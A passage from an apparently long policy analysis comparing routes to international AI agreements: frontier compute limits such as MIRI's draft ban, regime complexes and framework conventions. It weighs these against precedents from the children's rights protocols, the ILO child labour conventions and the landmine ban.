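MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the strictest of the three drafts considered here. It would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some models that were already public in 2025 were trained with more computation than the upper limit allows. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used about five times.

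Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify. Governments would check compliance with the research ban partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. A country could also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a site where it suspects a violation.

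The enforcement provisions are as severe as Downs and colleagues would predict for such a deep treaty. If sanctions failed, members could sabotage a violator's AI projects with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, destroy its hardware with military force. The other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips.

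MIRI has published two versions of who would run the treaty. In its paper, the first executive council consists of only the United States and China. Its annotated draft has a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A majority of that council could approve a challenge inspection, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone. That might reassure smaller states but make the treaty harder for Washington and Beijing to accept.

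Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would allow frontier development to continue unless government AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable, in which case governments would have to make the developer pause. The institutes would set a threshold of computing power and test models above it during development. Accredited private auditors could examine the developer's security and management. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and the United States and China would have to join for it to be effective.

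This would be easier for governments to accept than a fixed ban, but it depends on tests that are not yet reliable. The paper quotes the UK's institute as saying that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Rival governments could therefore disagree about whether the same results justify a pause.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) concentrates on how limits would end. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO agree to cap the computing power used in training. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, a period based on the shortest time yet taken to build a frontier data centre.

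Finke also argues that AI agreements should not simply copy the ozone treaties. The 1985 Vienna Convention committed governments to research and cooperation, and binding limits on emissions came only in a later protocol. Finke argues that AI is developing too fast for this sequence, so governments should impose limits first and use the time to work out when to lift them. Even so, a five-year term looks long compared with the figures in *Agreements Have a Clock*, where the agreement in the basic example breaks down before the end of the second year. MIRI's stricter control of chips might help an agreement last longer by making it harder to use chips in secret.

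### The leading powers have not joined direct talks

The main reply to all of these proposals is that the countries that matter most have not agreed to negotiate them. Neither the United States nor China signed even the non-binding Paris declaration on frontier AI, and MIRI concedes in its own paper that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist. Campaigners for a pause do not usually want one country to stop alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* points out that the campaign group Pause AI wants a treaty that China signs too. This answers the objection that a pause would hand China the lead, but the plan fails if China refuses to sign or cheats successfully.

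Something similar happened with nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it, both countries built large arsenals, and they took 17 years to agree even on the partial test ban. In the worked example, direct talks with such poor prospects would have a low *q*. If *q* is below 0.25 and direct talks mean giving up the child-safety treaty, starting with that treaty is better even if doing so is certain to end the frontier talks.

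Supporters of direct talks can answer that political will may change suddenly, for instance after a serious accident. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that when leaders decide to act, they will need measures that are ready to negotiate and adopt quickly. It recommends that governments begin now by locating AI chips, funding trials of verification methods and avoiding secret data centres. The United States could do much of this without China's agreement.

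## The case for separate agreements side by side

Advocates of both routes judge a child-protection agreement largely by its effect on frontier AI, but most child-rights organisations want governments to protect children whether or not a frontier treaty follows. Their argument does not depend on which subject comes first. Governments could negotiate on children, cyberattacks and frontier models at the same time, with different members in each set of talks, and judge each agreement by its own results.

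### What child-rights organisations ask for

In July 2026, as the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, 89 organisations, including Save the Children and Amnesty International, and 38 individuals signed 5Rights Foundation's joint statement, *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*. They wrote that there was already "no shortage of principles, commitments, or guidance". They asked governments to pass and enforce laws, but did not call for a new treaty.

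The signatories' first demand is precertification, which would require a company to show that an AI system affecting children is safe and respects their rights before selling it. They also want governments to ban designs that exploit children's vulnerabilities, such as human-like chatbots that encourage dependency, until companies can show that these designs respect children's rights and safety. Companies could train AI on children's images, voices or school records only with consent and a strict need. The signatories also call for an end to unlawful surveillance in schools, remedies for children whose rights a company has infringed, and a role for children in designing the systems that affect them. Precertification would cover any general-purpose chatbot that children use, but the signatories ask for no limit on training beyond the one on children's data.

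Save the Children's *Global coalition tells governments to make AI safe for children* (2026) stresses that governments already have these obligations to children under the Convention on the Rights of the Child. If so, they can start at once, even if a frontier treaty stalls. The argument is weaker for the United States, which has not ratified the convention and is home to many of the leading AI companies.

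One of the ten demands is to stop people from using weak protection in some countries to exploit children, which also goes beyond what a government can do alone. A country can keep an unsafe chatbot off its own market, but it cannot prosecute people who run an image generator abroad unless another government helps. That help requires some kind of international agreement, though perhaps a modest one.

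Negotiators of an agreement on children would still have to choose which of children's concerns to cover. Save the Children describes a consultation of more than 1,100 children from 49 countries. Their biggest concern about AI, at 68%, was that algorithms amplify fake information. Governments disagree far more about false information than about sexual images of children, so the easiest agreement to reach might leave out what these children worried about most.

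### The regime complex

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping agreements on one subject with no single body in charge. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced it in 2004 in a study of the rules on plant genetic resources. Robert Keohane and Victor later applied it to climate change, and *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, published by the Belfer Center in January 2010, summarised their argument. The complex they described included the UN climate convention, the World Bank, the G20, a scientific panel and deals between individual governments.

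Keohane and Victor gave three reasons why governments had not built a single system. The problems were too varied for one institution. Many states did not think a comprehensive deal would be worth the concessions. And governments had taken up the issue at different times, so they had invested in different institutions and resisted changing them. At least the first two reasons apply to AI. Its problems are also varied. Stopping abuse images, for example, takes police and prosecutors, while limiting training runs takes people who can inspect data centres.

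They also warned that efforts to create a comprehensive regime might divert attention from more promising work. This reverses the usual worry that small treaties will crowd out a large one. But they did not think that just any collection of agreements would work, and they proposed six tests: whether the parts fit together, whether anyone can hold members to account, whether members comply with suitable rules, whether the rules are clear, whether the arrangement can survive shocks, and whether it follows the science. The climate agreements of the time did badly on all six.

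The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, applies the idea to AI. They expect several institutions to share four jobs: assessing the science, setting standards, spreading the benefits, and protecting countries from dangerous uses of AI.

#### Speed and flexibility

Governments can move faster if they do not have to settle every issue at once. They can also start with declarations, as they did in 2026 with the UN-backed children's coalition and the Paris charter on protecting children. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses trade talks to illustrate how slow large negotiations can be. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38%. The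 later talks also covered many more subjects, which is another reason to keep agreements separate.

Governments can also bring together different countries for each problem. Klein and Patrick would use universal bodies for some tasks and small coalitions for others. Cihon and colleagues discuss a proposal to split the rules on military AI into separate treaties on testing, liability and use, so that powerful states could ratify at least a few. Similarly, the United States could join an agreement on abuse images without accepting any limit on training. Supporters of a frontier treaty would then lose the leverage that joint talks would give them.

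Having several institutions also limits the damage when one fails. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) welcome some duplication because it lets governments try different approaches and see which work. They compare AI governance to the internet, which has no central governing body, but acknowledge that engineers had to add security and privacy protections later. Trial and error suits rules for chatbots better than rules for frontier AI, where a first serious failure might be irreversible.

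#### Gaps and conflicts

In a regime complex, nobody is responsible for ensuring that the agreements cover every important problem. Cihon and colleagues noted in 2020 that international law did not clearly cover AI-enabled cyberwarfare or AI that could do every task better than people. Almost seven years later, the gap on frontier AI remains. One explanation, from *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), is that overlapping institutions can govern commercial AI but not the most strategic systems, because the United States and China treat those systems as a matter of rivalry. If so, governments could sign many agreements on consumer products without getting any closer to limits on training.

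Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, sees a further gap between governments and companies. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN member states committed to keeping their digital laws in line with human rights law, but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights. Companies make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI, including what to build and when to release it. More agreements between states will not change this unless governments also pass laws that bind the companies.

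Separate agreements can also work against each other. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly thirty years to agree on a remedy. An AI agreement that required companies to scan private messages for abuse images could similarly conflict with one that protected privacy.

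Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) would address such problems by strengthening existing institutions and coordination between them, which they consider more realistic than creating replacements. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* likewise argues that AI rules can be coherent without being identical, and gives the example of linking the G7's reporting framework for AI developers to the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. Better links can reduce conflict and duplication, but they cannot fill gaps in the rules that powerful states want to keep.

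#### Choice of forum

A state that dislikes the rules in one institution can take the subject to another, a practice known as forum shopping. Developed countries did this with intellectual property. According to Cihon and colleagues, they resisted attempts to address it in a UN trade body, pushed it to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then moved it to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. Weaker states can try this too, but the United States has led most of the successful moves.

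China may soon offer another forum for AI. In July 2025 it announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared its proposed design with 14 other AI institutions and agreements. WAICO would admit any sovereign state without a test of shared values and put economic development first. They found no established multilateral body that did both. The Western-led bodies focused more on rights and safety. In June 2026 WAICO still had no specified budget or voting rules.

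Such an organisation could weaken a child-safety or frontier agreement by giving reluctant states a less demanding alternative. It could also bring in countries that have played little part in AI governance so far. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while at least a hundred states belonged to none.

More institutions also mean more meetings, and small states and charities cannot send experts to all of them. Large companies and powerful governments can, so they may gain influence even if every institution is formally open to everyone.

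### Running two negotiations at once

The earlier worked example can help show when parallel talks make sense. Suppose states negotiate a child-safety treaty and a frontier treaty at the same time, and the frontier talks gain nothing from the child-safety treaty's verification. The child-safety treaty is worth 1 and the frontier treaty 4. As before, *q* is the chance that states build the frontier treaty's verification anyway, and *c* is the chance that the child-safety treaty stops the frontier talks. The parallel route is then worth, on average:

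1 + 4*q*(1 − *c*)

Going straight to frontier limits has an expected value of 4*q*, so parallel talks are better if *c* is below 0.25/*q*. The risk of crowding out must therefore be below 50% if *q* is 0.5, and below about 28% if *q* is 0.9. If states could sign the child-safety treaty later in any case, even a small risk of crowding out would favour the direct route, leaving aside the harm to children in the meantime.

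Starting with the child-safety treaty does better than parallel talks if all its verification carries over to the frontier treaty and the delay doesn't reduce the frontier treaty's value. But if delay halves that value, parallel talks are better whenever *q* exceeds 0.5. The case for parallel talks is therefore strongest for people who think that delay would greatly reduce the frontier treaty's value and that frontier talks have a better than even chance of success without help from a narrow treaty.

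### A framework convention with protocols

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas warn that isolated treaties could produce two rival sets of rules. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety while avoiding limits that threatened their lead in AI. China and countries that felt excluded might form another group and adopt rules on sharing AI's benefits and strict measures against its risks. These rules could conflict with those of the first group. Because treaties are hard to amend, a poor early bargain could also last for decades.

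Villalobos and Maas propose a framework convention open to all states. Unlike most framework conventions, it would immediately impose detailed duties wherever states already agree, and general commitments elsewhere. It would oblige members to negotiate a list of protocols, perhaps by set dates. Ideally, an international institution would verify compliance from the start. If governments would not accept that, the convention could set up a basic verification system that its conference of members could improve without a new protocol. To attract members, it could make access to markets or some of AI's benefits depend on compliance.

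#### Whether it keeps the advantages of both routes

The proposal would combine firm duties on agreed subjects with a permanent forum for negotiating on frontier AI. It would also reduce the risk of gaps, since governments could see from the list of protocols which subjects were missing. The Council of Europe's convention is not a fair test of this design because its general duties leave so much to each government.

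But the proposal depends on how much states agree on. Villalobos and Maas suggest that the convention could ban highly advanced systems that can plan over longer periods, might be misaligned or would be very easy to misuse. They point to UN resolutions in favour of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and to a growing view that some types or uses of AI should be off limits. This is weak support for such a ban, because companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and the United States and China stayed out of even the Paris declaration on frontier AI. Negotiators could lose both countries if they put the ban in the main treaty, but leaving it for a protocol would leave the hardest question unresolved.

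Protocols can also take a long time to enter into force. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. Two protocols to the UN biodiversity convention took 10 and 21 years. The ozone treaties, however, entered into force only a few months apart.

Villalobos and Maas mention the Basel Convention on hazardous waste as an example of mixing detailed and general rules. It regulated the movement of waste in detail but left liability for damage to a later protocol. Governments adopted that protocol in 1999, but 25 years later it had still not entered into force. A deadline for negotiations might help, but it cannot make states agree. Since 1970, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has required its members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, but the nuclear powers still have their weapons.

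A framework convention would also give states less flexibility, because they usually have to join the convention before they can join its protocols. A government that wanted only the rules on children would first have to accept the main treaty, including any rules on frontier AI. Some framework conventions avoid this by opening their follow-up agreements to states that haven't joined the convention, and a convention on AI could do the same for a children's protocol.

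The proposal therefore preserves the breadth of a comprehensive treaty better than the speed of separate ones. Villalobos and Maas themselves warn that some states might ratify the vague main treaty but refuse the protocols, and that a weak convention could give the false impression of comprehensive regulation and crowd out better solutions. Governments could reduce the delay by opening a children's protocol for signature on the same day as a short main treaty, but they would still have to persuade the leading AI powers to accept a frontier protocol.

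### Three questions that divide the views

The table sets out which findings on participation, the transfer of verification and the effect on later agreements would favour each view.

| Question | Begin with specific harms | Go straight to frontier limits | Run agreements side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do narrow agreements win over the states that matter? | The United States and China join narrow agreements and then accept harder duties | They stay out, or join only because the duties cost them little | Different states join different agreements, and few would accept a combined one |
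| Can states reuse the verification? | Most of the staff, methods and access carries over to frontier AI | Little carries over, so frontier AI needs its own system from the start | Little carries over, but each agreement's checks work for its own subject |
| What happens to later agreements? | Narrow agreements make broader ones more likely | Narrow agreements delay or replace broader ones | Narrow agreements have little effect either way |

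The case for a framework convention, by contrast, would be strongest if states that joined a general treaty usually went on to accept its protocols, and if narrow treaties with no planned next step usually stayed narrow.

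## Optional protocols and the worst forms of child labour

Treaties on children are a fairly direct test of whether states that stay out of a broad agreement will join a narrow one, because governments have written both kinds on closely related subjects. The UN's broad Convention on the Rights of the Child has three optional protocols. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, has a broad convention on the minimum age for employment and a narrower one on the worst forms of child labour.

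| Treaty | Adopted | Parties | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on the Rights of the Child | 1989 | 196 | Signed in 1995, never ratified |
| Protocol on children in armed conflict | 2000 | 173 | Joined in 2002 |
| Protocol on the sale and sexual exploitation of children | 2000 | 178 | Joined in 2002 |
| Protocol on complaints | 2011 | 53 | Has not joined |
| ILO Convention 138 on minimum age | 1973 | 177 | Has not joined |
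| ILO Convention 182 on the worst forms of child labour | 1999 | 187 | Joined in 1999 |

The figures for the first two protocols are from a 2024 count by the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child. Neither protocol had gained any more members by January 2026 (UN Geneva, 2026).

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child has more parties than any of its optional protocols. Of the states in the Convention, 24 have not joined the protocol on armed conflict and 19 have not joined the one on sexual exploitation. The United States, the only state outside the Convention, has joined both. The narrower treaties therefore added only one state, though an influential one.

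### What the first two protocols require

The protocols use the Convention's committee and many of its terms but bind states independently of it, as the Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child* explains. Many protocols are open only to parties to the main treaty, but these two are also open to states that have only signed the Convention, which allowed the United States to join.

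The protocol on armed conflict forbids governments from conscripting anyone under 18. They must also take "all feasible measures" to keep soldiers under 18 from taking a direct part in fighting. They may accept younger volunteers, but each government has to set a minimum age above 15 and declare it when it joins the protocol. Rebel groups may not recruit or use anyone under 18.

The other protocol requires states to make it a crime to sell children, prostitute them or produce and distribute sexual images of them. States must also close premises used for these crimes, seize the profits, help child victims recover and cooperate with foreign police. The protocol was the first treaty to define these offences, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Ratifies Two Protocols to Convention on Rights of the Child* (2002). Separate criminal-law treaties now cover the images too.

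### Why the United States joined the protocols

American officials took a leading role in drafting the Convention in the 1980s. President Clinton's government signed it in February 1995 but never sent it to the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority. Several senators strongly opposed it, above all Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. Opponents said it would let the UN decide what was best for American children and would weaken parents' rights. The Convention also covers education, health care and juvenile justice, which are largely state responsibilities in the United States.

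The protocols raised few of these objections. The Senate approved both on 18 June 2002, and the United States ratified them that December under George W. Bush, whose administration opposed the Convention itself. The Congressional Research Service explains that many people thought American law already met the protocols' standards.

In its resolution approving the protocol on sexual exploitation, the Senate stated that American law already fulfilled the protocol's obligations and that the government did not intend to pass new legislation (Congressional Record, 2002). The Senate found one gap, concerning crimes on American ships and aircraft, and added a reservation so that the gap would not put the country in breach. Joining on these terms is very close to what Downs and colleagues call a shallow agreement. The resolutions for both protocols also stated that the United States took on no obligations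 under the Convention by joining.

The protocol on armed conflict required more of the United States, which had sent 17-year-old soldiers to the Gulf War, Somalia and Bosnia and at first opposed a minimum age of 18 for combat. The Pentagon later changed its rules to keep 17-year-olds out of direct combat roles, as Human Rights Watch's *United States Ratifies Children's Rights Protocol* (2002) describes. Human Rights Watch partly credits its own campaign, so it is not a neutral source, but the Senate did require the Secretary of Defense to report within 90 days on how the armed forces were complying.

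The change was limited. The Senate interpreted "direct part" in hostilities to mean immediate action on the battlefield, so 17-year-olds can still transport weapons or serve in forward positions. The United States also kept its minimum age for volunteers at 17, with a parent's consent, and denied that the protocol gave the International Criminal Court any jurisdiction. Still, the United States, a major military power, accepted a rule about its own soldiers through a narrow treaty.

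#### The Convention did not follow

Twenty-four years later, the United States has still not ratified the Convention. In 2005 the Supreme Court ended the death penalty for crimes committed by minors, which removed one of the clearest conflicts between American law and the Convention, but ratification came no closer. The Obama administration supported the Convention's aims and reviewed it for years without sending it to the Senate.

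There is little sign that the protocols crowded out the Convention, either. The Senate's opposition was already strong in 1995, five years before governments adopted the protocols, so the United States would probably have stayed out of the Convention even without them.

Joining a protocol also did not secure lasting American support for related institutions. In a memorandum published in the Federal Register (2026), the president ended American participation in many international bodies, including the UN office on children in armed conflict, though the United States remains a party to the protocol on the same subject.

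China, by contrast, ratified the Convention in 1992, before joining the two protocols in 2002 and 2008. Both leading AI powers now belong to the protocols, but the narrow texts were necessary to bring in only the United States.

### The complaints protocol

The third protocol lets children complain to the Committee on the Rights of the Child, a group of 18 independent experts, but adds no new rights. Children must usually try the courts in their own country first. The committee can help the two sides reach a friendly settlement. It can also open an inquiry into grave or systematic violations, as Child Rights Connect's *OPIC Info Pack* (2020) explains. An inquiry may include a visit if the government agrees, which is the closest this system comes to an inspection. The committee's findings are not legally binding.

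Far fewer states have joined the complaints protocol than the first two protocols. By July 2015, some 15 years after governments adopted them, the first two had 159 and 169 parties. The complaints protocol is now almost as old as they were then and has 53 parties, based on a count of the dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Optional Protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child*. Serbia was the latest to ratify, in August 2026. Another 15 states have signed without ratifying. China, India, Russia, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom have not signed.

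Many members also accept only part of the procedure. A state has to opt in before other states can bring complaints against it, and just 14 have done so. Monaco has opted out of inquiries.

The low membership of the complaints protocol may not be a further point in favour of narrow treaties, because outside scrutiny seems to be a larger obstacle than breadth for the United States. A complaint can generally concern any right in the Convention, but the United States is a party only to the first two protocols, so if it joined, children could complain only about violations of those. It has stayed out anyway. Its apparent reluctance to accept scrutiny is a bad sign for anyone who hopes that a narrow AI agreement would bring inspectors into American laboratories.

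### Did the child labour treaty help its older rival?

The ILO began with narrow treaties, adopting ten conventions between 1919 and 1965 on the minimum age for particular kinds of work, including industry, farming, fishing and mining. Convention 138 brought these together in 1973. It requires a national policy to abolish child labour and a general minimum age of at least 15, or 14 at first in poorer countries. For work that endangers a young person's health, safety or morals, the minimum is normally 18.

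Few states joined at first, which was one reason for writing a narrower treaty. The ILO adopted Convention 182 on 17 June 1999 (NUS Centre for International Law, *1999 Convention concerning the Prohibition and Immediate Action*). The convention applies to everyone under 18 and covers slavery, trafficking, forced recruitment for war, prostitution, pornography, the use of children in crimes such as drug trafficking, and dangerous work. Each government decides which jobs count as dangerous, so a country where many 13-year-olds work on farms could join without having to end most of that work.

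ILO members ratified Convention 182 faster than any earlier ILO convention. All 187 had ratified it by August 2020, as UN News' *Convention on worst forms of child labour receives universal ratification* reported. The United States ratified it in December 1999, less than six months after the vote to adopt it, but has never ratified Convention 138.

For most other states, the question is whether joining the narrow treaty made them more likely to join the broad one. The table uses dates from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning minimum age for admission to employment* to show when states joined Convention 138, including new states that took over an earlier state's membership.

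| Period | States joining Convention 138 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1996 | 51 | 2.3 |
| 1997 | 7 | 7 |
| 1998 | 10 | 10 |
| 1999, before Convention 182 | 8 | – |
| 1999, after Convention 182 | 8 | – |
| 2000 | 21 | 21 |
| 2001 | 11 | 11 |
| 2002–2009 | 39 | 4.9 |
| 2010–2025 | 22 | 1.4 |

Convention 138 had 76 members when the ILO adopted the narrow treaty, and 101 more have joined since. The year with the most new members came just after the adoption. At first sight, this seems to strongly support starting with a narrow treaty.

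But the increase began in 1997, two years before the narrow treaty was adopted. Seven states joined Convention 138 that year and ten in 1998. Any estimate of the narrow treaty's effect therefore depends on how quickly states would have joined without it. Between June 1999 and the end of 2009, 79 states joined. About 24 would have done so at the average pace of 1975 to 1996, and about 105 at the pace of 1998.

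#### Other explanations

The ILO itself is a likely cause of the early increase. In 1995 it began a campaign for all its members to ratify its most important conventions, including Convention 138. In 1998 its members adopted a declaration that committed them to abolishing child labour whether or not they had ratified the relevant treaties. The same concern about child labour probably encouraged states both to write the narrow treaty and to join the broad one. Convention 182 may also have contributed to the increase, especially in 2000, but its effect cannot be distinguished from the campaign's by the dates.

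The later slowdown is also hard to interpret because 116 states had joined by the end of 2001. Fewer were left to persuade, and those were probably the most reluctant.

Some states joined the narrow treaty first and the broad one much later. Canada and Mexico ratified Convention 182 in 2000, but Mexico did not ratify Convention 138 until 2015 and Canada until 2016. Australia ratified Convention 182 in 2006 and Convention 138 in 2023. These cases fit the idea that a narrow treaty can be a stepping stone to a broader one, but the second ratification came about 15 to 17 years after the first.

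Bangladesh waited 21 years to ratify Convention 138, and trade was at least part of the reason it did. Munni (2022) reported in *Minimum age for employment 14* that the country was preparing to ratify while trying to keep the trade preferences that let its goods enter the European Union at reduced tariffs. EU officials monitoring labour rights were in the country from 13 to 18 March 2022, according to GSP Hub, a website on the EU's preference scheme, and Bangladesh ratified on 22 March. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, such as access to chips or markets, but they would have less effect on the United States and China than on a country that depends on exports to Europe.

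Ten ILO members, including the United States, New Zealand and Iran, have still not ratified Convention 138, but all ten have ratified the narrower Convention 182.

### Governments report on themselves

Neither the UN nor the ILO sends inspectors to check whether states comply with these treaties. Under the Convention on the Rights of the Child, a government reports to a committee of experts within two years of joining and every five years after that. The committee questions the government's officials in public and then publishes recommendations. Charities and other outsiders can submit their own reports, which makes it harder for a government to leave out embarrassing facts.

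Parties to the first two protocols must also submit an initial report on each within two years. Most then include later information in their reports on the Convention. The United States, which does not report on the Convention, must report on the protocols separately every five years. Its two most recent reports were due in 2022, and the UN issued them in October 2024. The Advocates for Human Rights' *United States of America* lists the country for review under the protocol on armed conflict at the committee's September 2026 session.

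Many governments do not report at all. In January 2026, initial reports were overdue from 37 parties to the protocol on armed conflict (about a fifth) and 47 parties to the protocol on sexual exploitation (about a quarter). Each count was one higher than the figure in UN Geneva (2025) a year earlier. During 2025 the committee received only one report under the two protocols combined.

The committee is also short of money. Because of the UN's cash crisis, it held only two of its three planned sessions in 2025, and it reviewed only 15 reports between its January 2025 and January 2026 meetings with states. At that rate, reviewing all 196 parties to the Convention once would take about 13 years. To review them all every five years, the committee would need to complete about 39 reviews a year.

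The ILO's system is somewhat stronger. Governments report on Conventions 138 and 182 every three years to an independent Committee of Experts, and trade unions and employers can comment. These groups have members in the workplaces concerned, so they may know things that a ministry does not. The experts then publish observations on individual countries. For example, their 2026 report covered Nepal's record under both conventions, according to Diplomat Nepal (2026). National labour inspectors usually carry out any inspections.

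Human Rights Watch (2020) argues that ratifying ILO treaties prompts national reforms and brings concrete change. That may well be true, but the number of ratifications cannot show it, because governments may join after reforming their laws or without changing much. For AI, the reporting system could provide experience in questioning governments and comparing their laws, but almost none in entering a data centre or measuring how much computing power a developer has used.

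### A protocol on education, and perhaps one on AI

Governments are now discussing a fourth protocol, on free education. The Convention requires only primary education to be free, and the protocol would add secondary school and at least one year of pre-primary education. The UN Human Rights Council set up a working group on 10 July 2024, according to Child Rights Connect's *Optional Education Protocol*.

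The working group's mandate is cautious. According to its full title, it is to "explore the possibility" of drafting a protocol (Children and Young People's Commissioner Scotland, *Briefing on proposed new Optional Protocol to the UNCRC*, 2025). It first met in September 2025, and Child Rights Connect's *Participation of Children in the Development of the CRC OP-FRED* lists a second session for September 2026, after regional consultations with children and governments.

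Progress seems slower than supporters expected. In April 2025, Child Rights Connect's *4th Optional Protocol to the UNCRC on Free Pre-Primary and Secondary Education* (2025) placed the later stages in 2026 and 2027. In June 2026, Child Rights Connect's *4th Optional Protocol to the UN Convention* (2026) still described a group that had to agree on whether a protocol was needed before it could work on a draft.

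Earlier protocols give an idea of how long the rest could take. Working groups on the first two began in 1994, governments adopted the texts in 2000, and both entered into force in early 2002. Governments negotiated the complaints protocol faster. The Human Rights Council created its working group in June 2009 and the General Assembly adopted the text in December 2011, but it did not enter into force until April 2014. If governments began work on an AI protocol in January 2027 and moved at these speeds, they would adopt it between mid-2029 and early 2033.

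No government appears to have formally proposed such a protocol. UN bodies have instead applied the existing treaties to AI. UN News reported that the Geneva coalition on children's rights and AI starts from the Convention. A joint statement on AI and children's rights by several UN agencies and experts (ITU, 2025) also addresses states as parties to the Convention and its protocols.

The main text in this approach is General comment No. 25, which the Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted in 2021. It explains how the Convention applies to digital technology and took effect as guidance without ratification. Sylwander (2026), in *Mapping the global impact of UNCRC General comment No. 25*, traced its influence on national laws. For example, a 2025 Brazilian statute refers to the comment and restricts the profiling of children and advertising targeted at them. By 2025, every committee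 review of a state also dealt with children's rights online.

The 5Rights Foundation funded Sylwander's research, and the report names it as one of the organisations that made the comment influential, so the finding of wide influence needs some caution. But the report also acknowledges that a general comment is not legally binding, and that some governments accept its authority in speeches but resist it when it would mean enforceable duties on companies.

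Reinterpreting the Convention is faster than negotiating a protocol, but it cannot bind the United States, which has signed the Convention without ratifying it. A protocol could bind the United States if its drafters again allowed states that have only signed the Convention to join. The American record suggests that the Senate would be most likely to accept a protocol that required little change to existing law and left the US government to check compliance.

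## The landmine and cluster munition bans and the talks on autonomous weapons

The United States joined two children's protocols because they required little of it. In the 1990s, campaigners against landmines instead pressed for a strict ban on one weapon and accepted that the largest military powers might stay out. Governments have spent 13 years discussing a narrow treaty on autonomous weapons, and some of its supporters now want to copy the landmine campaign.

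### How the landmine ban left a consensus forum

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close, sometimes decades after the war has ended. Governments first tried to restrict these mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework convention with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In May 1996 they agreed only to tighten the existing protocol on mines. Armies could still lay detectable mines if these either self-destructed after a time or were in marked and guarded areas.

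That October, Canada hosted about 50 governments that favoured going further. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Austria wrote the first draft. Governments had to endorse a total ban before they could take full part in the final talks, held in Oslo in September 1997. Delegates there could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote.

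At Oslo, the United States set conditions including an exception for mines in Korea, a delay of up to nine years and a right to withdraw in wartime. The other delegations refused, and the United States did not sign. Russia and China also stayed out, but 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty that December, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a network of charities and other groups, shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams, for helping to bring the treaty about (ICBL, *Landmine Monitor 2025*, 2025).

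The ban on blinding lasers shows that a forum that works by consensus can sometimes ban a weapon. In October 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all joined it. But armies had little need for such lasers, whereas many already relied on mines. The protocol also let armies keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs.

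### Duties and checks

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty may never use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, although they can ask for more time to clear it. They may keep a small number of mines for training. The treaty does not cover mines designed to destroy vehicles.

Each government reports yearly to the UN on its stocks, minefields and progress. If another member suspects a violation, it can ask for an explanation. The members can then vote by majority to send a fact-finding team, which the suspected state must let in. These powers are much stronger on paper than anything in the children's treaties, but members never sent a team in the treaty's first 25 years. The treaty sets no penalties. Greece should have destroyed its stocks by March 2008 and Ukraine by June 2010, but both still had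 mines in late 2025, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025).

Landmine Monitor, the ICBL's yearly report, does much of the checking that governments avoid. Its researchers compare official reports with evidence from the field, and governments and news agencies rely on their work because it has held up. Mines leave wounded people and fragments behind, an advantage that anyone checking on AI would lack. Mines in a closed military depot are harder for the researchers to count, and a secret training run would be harder still for outsiders to find.

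### Stocks, production, trade and casualties

By late 2025, 94 members had destroyed all their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total. More than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines. Landmine Monitor still listed 12 as producers, all outside the treaty. The list included China but not the United States, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be making or developing mines at the time.

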